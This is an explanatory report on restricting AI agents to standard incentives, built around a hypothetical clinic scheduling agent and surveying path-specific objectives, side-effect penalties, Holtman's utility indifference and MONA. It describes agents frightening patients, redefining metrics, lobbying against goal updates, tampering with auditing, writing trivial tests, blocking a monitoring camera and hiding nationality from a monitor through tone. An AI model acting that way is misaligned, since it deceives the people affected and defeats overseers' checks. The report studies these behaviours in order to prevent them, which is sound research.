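# The capability cost of restricting AI agents to standard incentives

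## What it means to restrict an agent to standard incentives

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Because it searches for whatever raises its score, it may find methods that nobody intended and that the people it serves would never have agreed to. Some safety proposals leave the agent's goal unchanged but restrict its methods. The agent works within the beliefs, rules and measurements it finds around it and does not change them to score better. This restriction makes the agent less capable because it also rules out some good methods.

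A hypothetical clinic has an agent run its appointment system and rewards it for reducing missed appointments. The agent can message patients, move bookings and write to the managers. It could offer each patient a time that fits their work shifts and bus schedule. It could explain to patients why a follow-up matters, or frighten them with messages that hint at cancer when cancer is unlikely. It could also ask the managers to open on Saturdays, or get "missed" redefined so that patients who never answered the reminder aren't counted.

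All five lower the number the clinic looks at. Better scheduling is what the clinic had in mind, and few people would defend the scare or the new definition. The explanation and the Saturday opening are harder to classify, because a good receptionist would try both, but they work by changing something the agent was supposed to treat as fixed.

### The working definition

Standard incentives are the rewards and penalties that a principal attaches to the assigned work, when the agent pursues them by the intended routes and treats people's minds, the rules and the way the work is measured as fixed. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case the clinic. An incentive-following agent acts on its standard incentives and does not try to alter them. This is a working definition, used throughout this report because the term has no fixed meaning in the research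 literature.

The agent can still respond to what is "taken as given." It may observe that a patient distrusts doctors and book accordingly, but it may not try to change that distrust to raise its score. Read strictly, the definition allows the clinic agent to improve its scheduling and rules out the other four options, including both the honest explanation and the scare. This reading is harsh, but it is a useful place to start because the loss of capability is easier to see before anyone makes exceptions.

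The weak point is the word "intended". Intentions are in the designers' heads, and an agent needs something more definite.

### Finding the levers on a diagram

Much of the formal framework comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), which represents an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. This is a graph without loops whose nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the utility it maximises, and other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally influences the second. The arrows into a decision come from the variables the agent knows when it decides.

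On such a graph one can ask which variables the agent would use as tools. An instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ exists, roughly, when the agent's decision can change its utility by way of $X$. Formally, under every optimal policy there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(X_d) - U \mid o\,] \neq 0$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes before deciding, $U$ is its total utility, and $U(X_d)$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it has under $d$ while everything else ran as it actually does. In the clinic, leave the bookings exactly as they are, but let patients be as frightened as the cancer message would have made them. If expected attendance moves, the agent has a control incentive on fear. In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues picture this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world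 only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that works only through $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there.

Fortunately there is a shortcut. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. For the clinic, with a few simplifying assumptions about what affects what, the check looks like this:

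| Variable | Can the agent change it? | Does it change the score? | Control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients' beliefs and fears | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opening hours | Yes, by asking | Yes | Yes |
| What counts as "missed" | Yes, by asking | Yes | Yes |
| Weather on the day | No | Yes | No |
| Receptionists' workload | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows show why the path has to run all the way from the agent's action to its reward. Snow keeps patients at home, so the agent would gain from a thaw, but no message it can send will cause one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the requirement that the agent be able to influence the variable, because an earlier definition counted things that an agent could never bring about. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive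 on its opponent's immediate resignation. The agent may well triple the number of phone calls the receptionists handle, but the extra calls don't increase its reward, so their workload is a side effect and the test leaves it out.

A path on the graph shows only that an incentive is possible given the structure of the situation. Whether it is strong, or present at all, depends on real quantities that the graph leaves out. An agent also may not act on an incentive it has. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that thin data, short training or a poor local optimum may keep a system from ever finding the manipulative route. It adds that a long planning horizon makes the route easier to find, because no recommender can addict a user in one step, though it might over many. A clinic agent trained on tomorrow's attendance has less to gain from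 frightening patients than one trained on attendance over five years.

More important for the definition, the test doesn't distinguish between the appointment times and the patients' fears. Both count as levers, so someone has to specify which levers the agent may not use.

### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls the out-of-bounds part of the world "delicate state". A state is delicate when it is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs.

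The clinic's levers are subtle for different reasons. Patients' beliefs and fears are subtle because there may be no defensible way to rank the levels of worry a patient could have about a probably harmless mole. Even if there is one, the clinic's software contractor is poorly placed to specify it. The definition of "missed" is subtle because of what Farquhar and colleagues call unenforceability. The clinic could state a penalty for tampering with the count, but if the penalty is computed from the same records, an agent that changes the records may also have switched off the penalty.

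Opening hours are a less clear case, because the value of Saturday opening is easy to state and managers can refuse. The best reason to put the hours off limits is one that Farquhar and colleagues call structural. Designers may choose not to reward an agent for some variable in order to keep roles separate, much as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands, whatever the political consequences. Here, managers set the hours and the agent fills them, but a clinic could reasonably divide the work differently. Farquhar and colleagues list deciding what is delicate among the moral choices that their method leaves to people.

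Drawing the boundary inside a patient's head is harder still. Even a bare reminder ("Tuesday, 10:40") works by changing what a patient has in mind. If the designers mark the whole mind as delicate, the agent loses its reason to send the reminder as well as its reason to scare the patient. So they have to separate "remembers the date" from "believes the follow-up matters". Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often ambiguous which nodes belong in a diagram, and that an AI system may not internally represent a person's beliefs, a person's preferences and itself as separate things, even if the diagram gives "fear" its own node.

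Removing an agent's incentive to influence delicate state makes its behaviour safe only if the state is also stable, which no choice of boundary can guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it. Their example is a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. Patients' peace of mind is stable in this sense if ordinary booking messages rarely terrify anyone. But a routine text with "Oncology" in the sender line might terrify a patient, and an agent with no incentive to influence patients' fear would still send it. One bad example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem.

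### No incentive, a prohibition, or a penalty

"The agent must not manipulate patients" can mean that the agent has no incentive to influence patients' beliefs, that a rule forbids it from doing so, or that it is penalized for any effect on those beliefs. People easily confuse these meanings, and the clinic agent behaves differently under each.

Suppose first that the designers remove the incentive by training the agent on an objective that excludes whatever it gains by influencing patients' beliefs. The agent still schedules as well as it can. But a frightening message now scores no better than a neutral one, so the agent has no reason to write one, or to explain why follow-ups matter. It also doesn't try to keep patients calm. If a news story alarms the neighbourhood and everyone turns up, the agent plans for a full waiting room. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish having no intention to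 affect a state from trying not to affect it and from trying to hold it constant.

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as removing the incentive. Carroll and colleagues class this sort of method as hiding the incentive, because the optimisation runs on a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which the system's outputs do not affect the delicate state. They reserve "removing" mainly for cases where designers limit what the system can do to people or make influencing them not worthwhile for it. "Hiding" seems the more careful description, because in the actual clinic fear would still raise attendance, and retraining the agent on raw attendance figures would restore the incentive.

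Prohibiting a behavior does not remove the incentive for it. Suppose the clinic keeps its original reward but adds a rule that no message may mention cancer. Frightening messages still increase the reward, so the best policy may be to send the most frightening message the rule allows, perhaps "the doctor would prefer to discuss your results in person". Tightening the rule helps until it begins to block the reminders. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, and are too rigid otherwise. For example, an agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it cannot break the eggs. An advantage of prohibiting a behavior over removing the incentive is that a prohibition also covers accidents. If the rule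 bans "Oncology" from the sender line, no patient sees the word there, even when the agent has no incentive to frighten anyone.

A penalty puts a price on influence. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ measures how far the resulting state lies from some baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference costs. The clinic agent will frighten a patient whenever the gain in attendance exceeds the charge. It will explain on the same terms. If $d$ counts lasting changes in belief, a scare that wears off by the weekend could even come out cheaper than an understanding that stays for life, which is the opposite of what the clinic would want.

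Much then depends on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that a choice that seems harmless can create new bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. In their small grid world with a sushi conveyor belt, an agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt before a hungry customer can eat it. A clinic agent with the same penalty would work against a public health campaign, because the campaign changes what patients believe. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, this incentive disappears, but the agent gains a reason to undo its own effects, which is called offsetting. Their agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A clinic agent might similarly persuade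 a patient to attend and afterwards persuade them that follow-ups are a waste of time.

Krakovna and colleagues eliminate both problems in their test worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized once for each change. They also replace a measure that gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They do not claim that their method is complete. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues work on the approach by replacing the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts during operation, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

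The working definition requires that an agent have no incentive to use minds, rules or measurements as means to its goals, but the agent may still affect them. Designers can add prohibitions and penalties, and probably should where accidents would do serious harm, but these have drawbacks of their own.

### Steering by reward and punishment

"Following incentives" has an older sense in economics that is easy to confuse with this one. Gary Becker modelled criminals as rational people who weigh what an offence would bring against the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment. On this view, getting people to behave well is mostly a matter of setting the odds of being caught and the fines, whatever their characters.

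*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to language models. A solver answers programming problems and can gain from an answer that is persuasive but wrong. An auditor weighs the resources that monitoring takes against the value of catching such answers. An optimiser adjusts the rewards of both to serve the principal's goals. Harsher penalties deter the solver but can also weaken the auditing, plausibly because checking is less worthwhile when there is less to catch. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, Agarwal and colleagues report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same outlook to the much larger danger of AIs trying to seize power. It proposes training AIs to choose, for instance, a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that they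 prefer modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over.

Scholars disagree about whether AI agents respond to incentives in this way. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that pay-for-performance schemes rely on a self-interest that AI agents arguably lack, that building self-interest in might make misalignment worse, and that these agents often lack competence rather than motivation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies in effect that the agents already pursue goals, such as finishing a coding task or planning an event, and that incentives can therefore influence them. The two positions are closer than they look, because a penalty can work on an agent that doesn't care about money if it affects something the agent pursues. For example, the clinic agent will respond to a deduction from its score even though it has no use for a bonus.

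What deterrence does need is an agent that leaves the deterrent alone. Let $g$ be the gain from misconduct, $p$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty. Misconduct pays when $g > pF$, and the principal can always stop it by raising $F$. Now let the agent, at a cost $c$, lower the chance of detection to $p'$. Tampering and then misbehaving beats behaving well when

$$g > p'F + c$$

If the agent can reduce $p'$ to zero, the penalty $F$ no longer matters, and the agent benefits whenever $g > c$. Suppose frightening messages are worth 10 points to the clinic agent, auditors catch them one time in five, and the penalty is 100 points. The expected loss of 20 points deters the agent. But if it can get alarming messages reclassified as "health information", which the auditors do not read, for an effort equivalent to 4 points, it gains 6 points overall, however large the penalty is.

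Human offenders bribe and lobby too, and legal systems cope by making bribery a separate offence and by making it hard for most people to influence the courts. In the terms above, they keep $c$ high. That may work for some AI agents, but it looks less promising for an agent that helps run the records used to audit it. Deterrence therefore depends on the restriction, at least where enforcement is concerned. Either the agent takes detection and punishment as given, or somebody has to make sure that it cannot influence them.

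An agent can also influence the terms of an incentive scheme without altering any records. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who infers each agent's profile and tailors an incentive to it, to encourage sustainable choices. An agent that already prefers the sustainable option may do better by simulating a different profile. The pretence has some disadvantage for the agent, but it makes a more favourable offer more likely. A forum essay, *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences*, gives a simpler example. A hungry dog works harder for its trainer as long as obeying looks like the best way to get food. When the trainer can't see the dog, or when there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes it less helpful.

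### Incentives that other parties set

Parties other than the clinic also attach consequences to what its agent does. The developer trained the underlying model before the clinic got it. A health regulator can fine the clinic for misleading patients, an insurer may pay a bonus for good attendance, and a pharmacy might offer the agent a reward for steering patients its way. *Incomplete Contracts*, which applies the economics of contracting to AI alignment, observes that courts enforce some agreements between a principal and an agent, while private parties enforce others by imposing social sanctions or cutting off valuable relationships. So even an ordinary employee answers to people other than the employer.

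The working definition gives the principal a special role in sorting these. Laws and fines are rules the agent takes as given, so it complies with them and does not campaign for weaker ones. The agent pursues rewards from outsiders only when the principal has adopted them, so it ignores the pharmacy's reward unless the clinic signs up. An uncomfortable consequence is that if the clinic passes on a bad incentive, an incentive-following agent will pursue it, though by proper means.

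Incentives are harder to sort in practice. A fine on the clinic changes the agent's behaviour only if someone writes it into the agent's objective or instructions. *How to Count AIs* proposes that the law hold AI agents themselves accountable. The state would then give agents incentives directly, as the principal does, and the two sets of incentives might conflict.

The path test treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, but outside parties react to the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their Alignment Forum post that an agent can behave as if it had a control incentive even when the single-agent test finds none, because other parties have adapted to it. Suppose a regulator revises its rules every year in response to what clinics' agents have been doing, and the clinic retrains its agent every year on the results. Over several rounds, the agent could end up shaping the rules it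 works under, even though a diagram of a single year, with the regulator's behaviour fixed, would show no path from the agent's messages to the next year's rules.

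## How the restriction is built and how its cost is measured

The path test in the previous section finds the variables that an agent would gain by influencing, but running the test doesn't change how the clinic's agent behaves. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that such analysis describes the incentives in a given causal graph, and that an incentive changes behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. To restrict the agent, designers have to change what it maximises. Path-specific objectives do this by excluding the agent's influence on chosen variables, such as patients' fear, from its calculation. A later method, MONA, excludes the agent's own future rewards instead. Both methods usually lower the agent's score, but they may or may not make it less useful to the clinic.

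### Path-specific objectives, step by step

Path-specific objectives come from the paper that defined delicate state. In the clinic, the designers would first sort what the agent can affect at each time step $t$ into two groups. The robust state $S_t$ is what the agent may freely work on, such as bookings, free slots and who turned up. The delicate state $Z_t$ is, in this example, patients' fear. The diagram has nodes for both states, the agent's action and its reward. Arrows run from the action to both states, and each state can affect the other over time.

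The designers then delete every arrow into fear that starts at the agent's action or at the robust state. Deleting only the arrows from the action would still let the agent frighten patients indirectly, by booking them into the cancer wing. The designers keep the arrows that start at fear, so the agent may still plan for the fact that frightened patients turn up more often.

Fear now needs a value from somewhere else. The designers pick a default action $\bar a$, such as a plain reminder for the next free slot, and estimate how frightened each patient would have been if the agent had taken it. This estimate is the baseline, and they use it whatever action the agent is considering. The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is then

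$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) - U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action, and $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$ is the total utility if $a$ changes everything except the delicate state. Both terms assume that the agent carries on with its expected policy afterwards. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent simply picks the $a$ with the highest first term. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the edited diagram has no path from the action through the delicate state to utility, which means that an agent trained on this objective has no control incentive on it.

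A patient might attend 70% of the time when given an ordinary slot and 80% of the time when given one that fits her bus schedule. A frightening text message would raise either rate by 15 percentage points.

| Action | Actual chance of attending | Chance with fear held at its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, ordinary slot | 70% | 70% |
| Frightening text, ordinary slot | 85% | 70% |
| Plain text, better slot | 80% | 80% |
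| Frightening text, better slot | 95% | 80% |

An ordinary agent chooses the last row. The path-specific agent chooses the better slot but has no preference between the two texts, so something irrelevant could break the tie. For example, if the clinic pays by the character and the frightening text is shorter, the agent will send the frightening text.

The baseline is harder to get right than it looks in the table, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate it. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which designers simulate how the delicate state would evolve under a policy they trust. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how fear usually drifts. The crudest is to keep fear at its present value, which works if fear changes little. All three remove the incentive as long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's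 action, even indirectly. If the designers instead used the fear that the agent's own messages cause, they would be back to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Unlike a side-effect penalty, this method does not penalise the agent for departing from the baseline.

### Barging past someone and recommending articles

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method in a tiny world where an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way.

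The designers treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path" in the agent's calculation. There, the short way stays blocked whatever the agent does, so it takes the long way and scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues check the result with an "oracle" score, which subtracts 11 points for barging to reflect what the designers really wanted. The standard agent's oracle score is −1, while the restricted agent's is still 1.

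The restriction therefore lowers the score by 9 points and raises the value by 2 points. The score is the number that the agent maximises, and the value is what the principal wanted that number to represent. Arguments about the capability cost of a safety method easily go wrong when one side means lost score and the other means lost value.

When Farquhar and colleagues give the restricted agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the path is already clear. Its average score rises to 1.43 and its oracle score falls to 0.9.

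In this example, the agent cannot ask the person to step aside. Even if it could, asking would gain it nothing, because the restriction holds the person's position at "on the path". The agent would take the long way round without asking. The clinic agent gives up honest explanation for the same reason, and a better estimate of the baseline would not change that.

The second experiment uses Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click return more often, and users become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them. Training regularly replaces the worst recommenders in a population with copies of the best. By default, this process gradually encourages predictable users to stay and develop even more predictable tastes.

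Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may properly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then score the recommenders with preferences held at a baseline. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time. The method can therefore have little effect on accuracy and training time, at least in a small simulation where the designers know every causal link.

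The drift did not stop, however. Preferences moved even when a completely random policy chose the articles.

### Why opinions can still change

An agent can choose only among the messages available to it. If every article on a site makes readers angrier, readers will get angrier however the site picks the articles. An accurate recommender can increase the shift in users' tastes without aiming to, because it shows people more of what they already like, and in the simulation repetition causes that shift. Farquhar and colleagues observed this with a rival method that moves the recommenders between groups of users. The method looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and caused more drift.

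The restriction does stop an agent from deliberately accepting a worse result now in order to change people's minds and do better later. Suppose a patient has four appointments and the agent can use its first letter either to remind her of the date or to frighten her. With the reminder, she attends each appointment 70% of the time, an average of 2.8 visits. With the frightening letter, she attends the first only 60% of the time because she wasn't reminded, but fear then sets in and she attends the other three 95% of the time, an average of 3.45 visits. An ordinary agent therefore sends the frightening letter. The restricted agent calculates the letter's effect with her fear held at its baseline, expects only 2.7 visits, and sends the reminder.

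A harder problem arises when the delicate state always moves with something the agent may use. Suppose the designers allow the agent to tell patients what an appointment is for, and treat only fear as delicate. In the clinic's records, every letter that named a suspected disease raised both knowledge and fear, and attendance rose. A model trained on those records can attribute the whole rise to knowledge. Holding fear fixed then has no effect, so the agent keeps naming diseases. More records of the same kind would not help, because no letter raised one without the other.

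Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent may systematically influence a delicate state, even without an incentive to, when that state carries information about the agent's utility. They credit this point to Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. They respond by claiming safety only where the delicate state is stable. This is fair, but it does little to protect the patient who opens the letter, and the clinic would still need someone to monitor how frightened its patients are.

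The method also requires a causal model, which designers cannot obtain by running more trials alone. Suppose a move to the cancer wing makes a patient more likely to attend, both because the wing is near her bus stop and because it frightens her. To calculate the objective, designers need to know how often she would attend if the new location affected her journey but not her fear, and no patient is ever in that position. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise, except for effects within a single time step. Designers have to estimate it in a simulation, using further assumptions. They also need some way of observing the delicate state, which is hard when that state is a person's beliefs.

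If the designers overestimate how frightened patients already are, the agent expects more patients than it gets and schedules badly, but it still has no reason to scare anyone. It is more serious to leave out of the diagram an arrow for one of the agent's effects on patients' fear, because the agent may then regain the incentive to scare them.

### Indifference to a change of goal

Rules and goals also change while an agent is at work, and an incentive-following agent should neither push for such changes nor resist them. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, studies an agent whose owners can upload a new reward function at any time. Left alone, such an agent has a reason to influence what they upload. Holtman's remedy is to compensate it. When the owners replace an old reward function $p$ with a new one $i$, the agent receives a one-off balancing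 term

$$V_p - V_i$$

where $V_p$ is the total reward it could have expected under the old function and $V_i$ the total it can expect under the new one. The agent then expects the same total either way, so it gains nothing by lobbying.

In Holtman's first test world, the agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public decides after six steps that it no longer wants petrol cars. The agent can divert a tenth of a step's output to lobbying to delay this change. An agent without the balancing term lobbies whenever lobbying works, and can prevent the change entirely if its influence is strong enough. An agent with the balancing term never lobbies.

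A small change to the world brings some of the lobbying back. Holtman adds a public that will disable the petrol machinery if the factory keeps making petrol cars after the update. The compensated agent would obey the update, but its compensation is based on an imagined future in which an agent that still values petrol cars disobeys and the public disables its machinery. The compensation is therefore worth less than continuing undisturbed, so at intermediate levels of influence the agent lobbies to delay the update. At higher levels it stops lobbying again, which Holtman finds encouraging. He claims only that his safety layer suppresses the incentive partially, and sometimes fully.

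Indifference also wastes resources. The compensated agent plans as if its goal will never change, even when it can predict the change perfectly. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". In one run, just before the switch to electric cars, the agent can stop production for a step to build equipment that raises petrol car output from 10 to 16 per step. It does so and loses ten cars of production, but the update arrives at once and it never uses the equipment.

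Holtman regards this as only partly a defect. He compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar subsidies until the day the policy changes, although its staff know the policy has failed. An official who planned around the coming change might also start trying to influence it. Still, if a clinic's managers have announced that a branch will close in January, an agent that spends December optimising the branch's spring bookings is wasting its effort. Holtman suggests extra penalty terms to offset some of these side effects, so designers who anticipate the loss can recover part of it.

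### MONA and the overseer's foresight

Path-specific objectives and Holtman's balancing term both require designers to specify in advance which variable the agent should leave alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Their method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes early steps that set up an undeserved reward later. For example, a clinic agent might first get alarming messages reclassified and then send them.

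In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus all the reward it expects afterwards. A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's real consequences. In the clinic, a manager would read each proposed booking and message and judge how useful it looked. The agent would learn from the manager's judgement and never from whether the patient came.

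In the causal diagram, MONA differs from path-specific objectives in that the agent keeps its control incentive on the current state and current rewards but has none on any later state or reward. It therefore has no reason to set up a trick three steps ahead, even if it knows how the trick works. It still has a reason to impress the overseer now, so a single message that looks helpful to the manager but frightens the patient can earn full reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step.

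They test the method in three environments. In the first, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An automatic grader checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model got the same feedback and received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The base model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had prompted it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the models learned.

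The loan environment has a score ceiling that makes the cost easy to see. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicts the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality is

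$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agent scored above that ceiling without setting off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same facts more grudgingly when the applicant was English, and then to reject the application because of the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and an agent that used nationality perfectly would score 1, so fairness lowers the score by up to 0.6. The researchers prefer the fairer outcome, so by their standard the restriction loses no value.

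The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn the reward twice. Agents learn this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it coped better with poor guidance from the overseer but also became more likely to block the camera.

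The protection depends on how the overseer judges actions. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The agent soon learned to slip nationality past the monitor again, this time to influence the copy, because approval now depended on real outcomes. The safest method is for the overseer to judge only whether an action would help them carry out their own plan, but this also limits the agent most. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge whether an action looks useful assuming the agent will continue, because people can evaluate plans they couldn't have made themselves.

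Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA prevents an agent from learning brilliant strategies that its overseer cannot understand, as well as harmful ones. Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. In 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of the day, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

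They also prove two results about the size of the loss. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the MONA agent is also optimal. Both results are about measured reward, which can differ from what people want. In Camera Dropbox, the policy that earns the most measured reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who perfectly foresaw measured reward would approve of blocking it. The researchers avoided this by taking their approval from a policy that behaved as intended. For approval to work this way, an overseer has to foresee which actions lead to the outcomes people want.

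In practice the overseer will often be another trained model, a case Heath (2026) examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He confirmed from the original project's published data that the ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent with a perfect overseer never did and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. He then built overseers from simple classifiers that predict whether an action leads to intended or hacked behaviour. With the best of these, the agent never hacked but completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

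Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once, so the difference of 88 percentage points should not be read as the capability cost. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might restore the lost performance or bring the hacking back. His experiment does show that a hacking score of zero means little without a measure of how much work the agent completed.

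### What the restriction costs the clinic

The clinic's five options can now be compared on one scale, using invented numbers. The unit is missed appointments per month. Harm is measured in the same unit, so a harm of 15 is as bad for the clinic and its patients as 15 missed appointments.

| Option | Reduction in the count | Appointments really saved | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better scheduling | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
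| Honest explanation | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Frightening messages | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| New opening hours | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Redefining "missed" | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We assume that the effects are additive. Each patient gets either an explanation or a scare, and the managers will grant the agent one request, either for new hours or for a new definition.

An unrestricted agent maximises the count. It schedules well, frightens patients because that adds 20 to the count while explaining adds 15, and gets "missed" redefined because that adds 25 while new hours add 10. The restricted agent follows the strict reading of the working definition and only schedules. An ideal agent does whatever is best for the clinic and its patients.

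| Agent | What it does | Score | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Schedules, frightens, redefines | 65 | 25 |
| Restricted | Schedules | 20 | 20 |
| Ideal | Schedules, explains, extends hours | 45 | 45 |

The restriction lowers the score by 45. The restricted agent's value is 5 lower than the unrestricted agent's and 25 lower than the ideal agent's. All three figures are correct, and a vendor, a regulator and a patient might each have reason to quote a different one.

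Only 5 of the 45 points of lost score represent a net benefit. Redefinition accounts for 25 points and saves no appointments. Frightening messages account for the other 20, and they do bring people in, but they also do harm worth 15 points. A manager who looks only at the monthly count will see one agent at 65 and another at 20, and may well conclude that the restricted agent is less than a third as good.

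The 25 points lost against the ideal agent are a better guide to what the clinic should try to recover. They consist entirely of the honest explanation (15) and the new hours (10). But the clinic can't buy an ideal agent, so it should use the 5-point figure when choosing between two real products, because that figure compares them directly.

A MONA agent would fall at a different point on this scale, because MONA doesn't exclude explanations as such. If the manager who scores its actions recognises that explaining and opening on Saturdays are worthwhile, and rejects the other two options, the agent could deliver the full 45. If the manager mistakes frightening messages for conscientious ones, the agent will learn to send them. The loss under MONA therefore depends on what the overseer can foresee, whereas under path-specific objectives it depends on what the designers treated as delicate.

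The harm of 15 is the least certain number in the account. In the barging world, Farquhar and colleagues could subtract 11 points for pushing someone into a river because they had built the world. They offered no such figure for the recommender because they did not know what a good change in users' preferences would look like. This difficulty is inherent in the method, since calculating the lost value requires assigning a value to changes in the delicate state, which the designers could not do in the first place. Lost score is easy to measure, so it is likely to dominate any comparison of products, even though it is less informative than lost value.

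Simple addition also leaves out interactions. Saturday opening would give the agent more slots to schedule, so the two together might save more than 30 appointments. The restricted agent's figure of 20 is right only if its ordinary messages do no harm. If it sends alarming texts because it is indifferent to fear, and those texts do harm worth 5, it delivers only 15, and the cost against the unrestricted agent doubles to 10.

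### When the cost is zero or negative

In this example, the value lost by restricting the agent is the 20 appointments that frightening messages save, minus the harm those messages do. If the harm is 20 instead of 15, no value is lost. If it is 30, the unrestricted agent delivers only 10, and the clinic is better off by 10 with the restricted one. In the cases of the barging agent and the MONA programmer, the restricted agent likewise scored lower but did better by the measure that mattered.

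Rare disasters can have the same effect. Suppose the frightening messages also carry a 1% chance each month of a scandal that harms the clinic as much as 1,000 missed appointments. The expected harm is equivalent to 10 missed appointments a month, and avoiding it turns the restriction's net loss of 5 into a net gain of 5. But in most months there is no scandal and the unrestricted agent looks better, so a clinic that learns only from experience could take years to discover the benefit.

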